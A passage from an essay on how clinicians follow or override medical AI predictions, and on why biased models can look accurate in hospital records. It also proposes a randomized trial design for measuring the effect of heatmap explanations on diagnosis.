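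Clinicians respond very differently to other tools. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI and the radiologists' reports differed in some respect on 546 of 650 scans, and a chest radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report on all but two. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was right. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* lists override rates of 17.3% for one product that detects bleeding in the brain and 22.7% for another. Users of the second product may be more careful, or it may be wrong more often.

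Hospital alert systems have the same problem. Strong and colleagues describe a sepsis tool whose evaluators tracked mortality and how often alerts led to action. A high rate of action is desirable only if the alerts are accurate.

The nearest everyday counterpart to the Michigan experiment is a chest X-ray program for primary care doctors that shows heatmaps. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors said the heatmap helped them locate a single abnormality. They had also noticed that the program tended to overreport disease, because its makers or operators had set it to miss as little as possible. Some preferred to wait for the radiologist's report before acting on an abnormal result. Doctors can evidently learn a tool's general tendency through use. But these doctors had a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's, and an excess of false alarms is much easier to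 notice when it affects all patients than when it is confined to patients over 80.

### Why a biased model can look accurate in hospital records

A systematic error may also corrupt the records that a hospital would use to find it. In the earlier made-up example, the age model gives a high score to 100 older patients, 40 of whom have pneumonia, and doctors who see the scores diagnose it in 58. The hospital's records then show 58 cases, so an auditor who checks the model against them will conclude that it was right about 58 patients, when it was right about only 40. If the doctors deferred to the model more often, its measured accuracy would be even higher.

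Patients' later reports may not correct the mistake. At Penda, patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Physicians reading the same record also often disagree. Agreement between Penda's raters on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

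Clinicians also choose which advice to reject. If an AI makes 70 absurd errors and 30 believable ones, and doctors reject only the absurd ones, they override 70% of its errors. The same doctors would override none of the errors of a model whose bias produces only believable ones. In 2024, Penda's clinicians also chose when to ask for advice, using the tool in 47% of consultations. If they asked mainly when they were unsure, they would have followed a larger share of its advice than if they had used it in every consultation.

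*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compared an AI's readings of heart ultrasound scans with clinicians' readings. The two agreed about equally often for men and women, but less often for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. More disagreement in one group of patients is a useful warning that the model may be biased, but it would also occur if those patients were harder to diagnose.

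### What a direct test would need

A hospital cannot deliberately show doctors wrong predictions for real patients, but it can randomize whether they see an explanation. For example, a hospital that already uses a pneumonia model with heatmaps could have doctors enter an initial diagnosis for each new patient, then randomly show them the model's score alone, the score with a heatmap, or nothing. If the model runs in all three cases, the hospital can use the group that sees nothing to measure how often doctors make the model's mistakes on their own. The other two groups differ only in the heatmap, so comparing them measures its effect.

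Someone then has to establish the right diagnosis independently of the doctor and the model, even for patients on whom they agreed. Abaluck and colleagues could do this for malaria with a blood test. Diagnosing pneumonia this way would require a panel of physicians who haven't seen the model's score, and probably some extra tests.

To compare results from the ward with those from the survey, the same doctors would later diagnose written vignettes based on patients from their own hospital, with the same scores and heatmaps. Rousseau and colleagues used a similar method, disguising obstetricians' past cases. If wrong scores lowered doctors' accuracy by 11 points on the vignettes and 5 on the ward, the vignettes exaggerated the harm by a factor of about two.

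Such a test would have to be large. Suppose doctors are right 62% of the time when the model is wrong, and heatmaps raise this to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the test would need about 720 patients with a wrong score in each of the two groups whose doctors see scores. If the model is wrong about one patient in 20, those groups would need about 29,000 patients in total. Penda's clinics saw more than that in under three months, but a single hospital would not have nearly enough patients with respiratory failure. Randomizing doctors instead of patients would take even more patients, but if patients are randomized, a doctor who learns from one patient's heatmap to distrust the model may carry that lesson over to patients without one.

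The studies in Kenya and Nigeria each have part of this design. Penda randomized which clinicians saw the advice and logged it for the rest, but the advice and its written reasons always appeared together. In Kano, the researchers had each health worker's plan before and after the feedback and an independent check on the patient, but the health workers knew that someone else would provide the treatment. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* has a set of local vignettes from Kenya, but used them to compare AI with clinicians, not to see how clinicians respond to AI.

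Testing a model with a known bias is harder still, because a hospital that discovers the bias has to correct the model or stop using it. The evidence would have to come from before the discovery. If the hospital had been randomizing whether heatmaps were shown, rather than showing them to everyone, it could go back to the affected patients and check whether doctors who saw the heatmap had followed the model less often.
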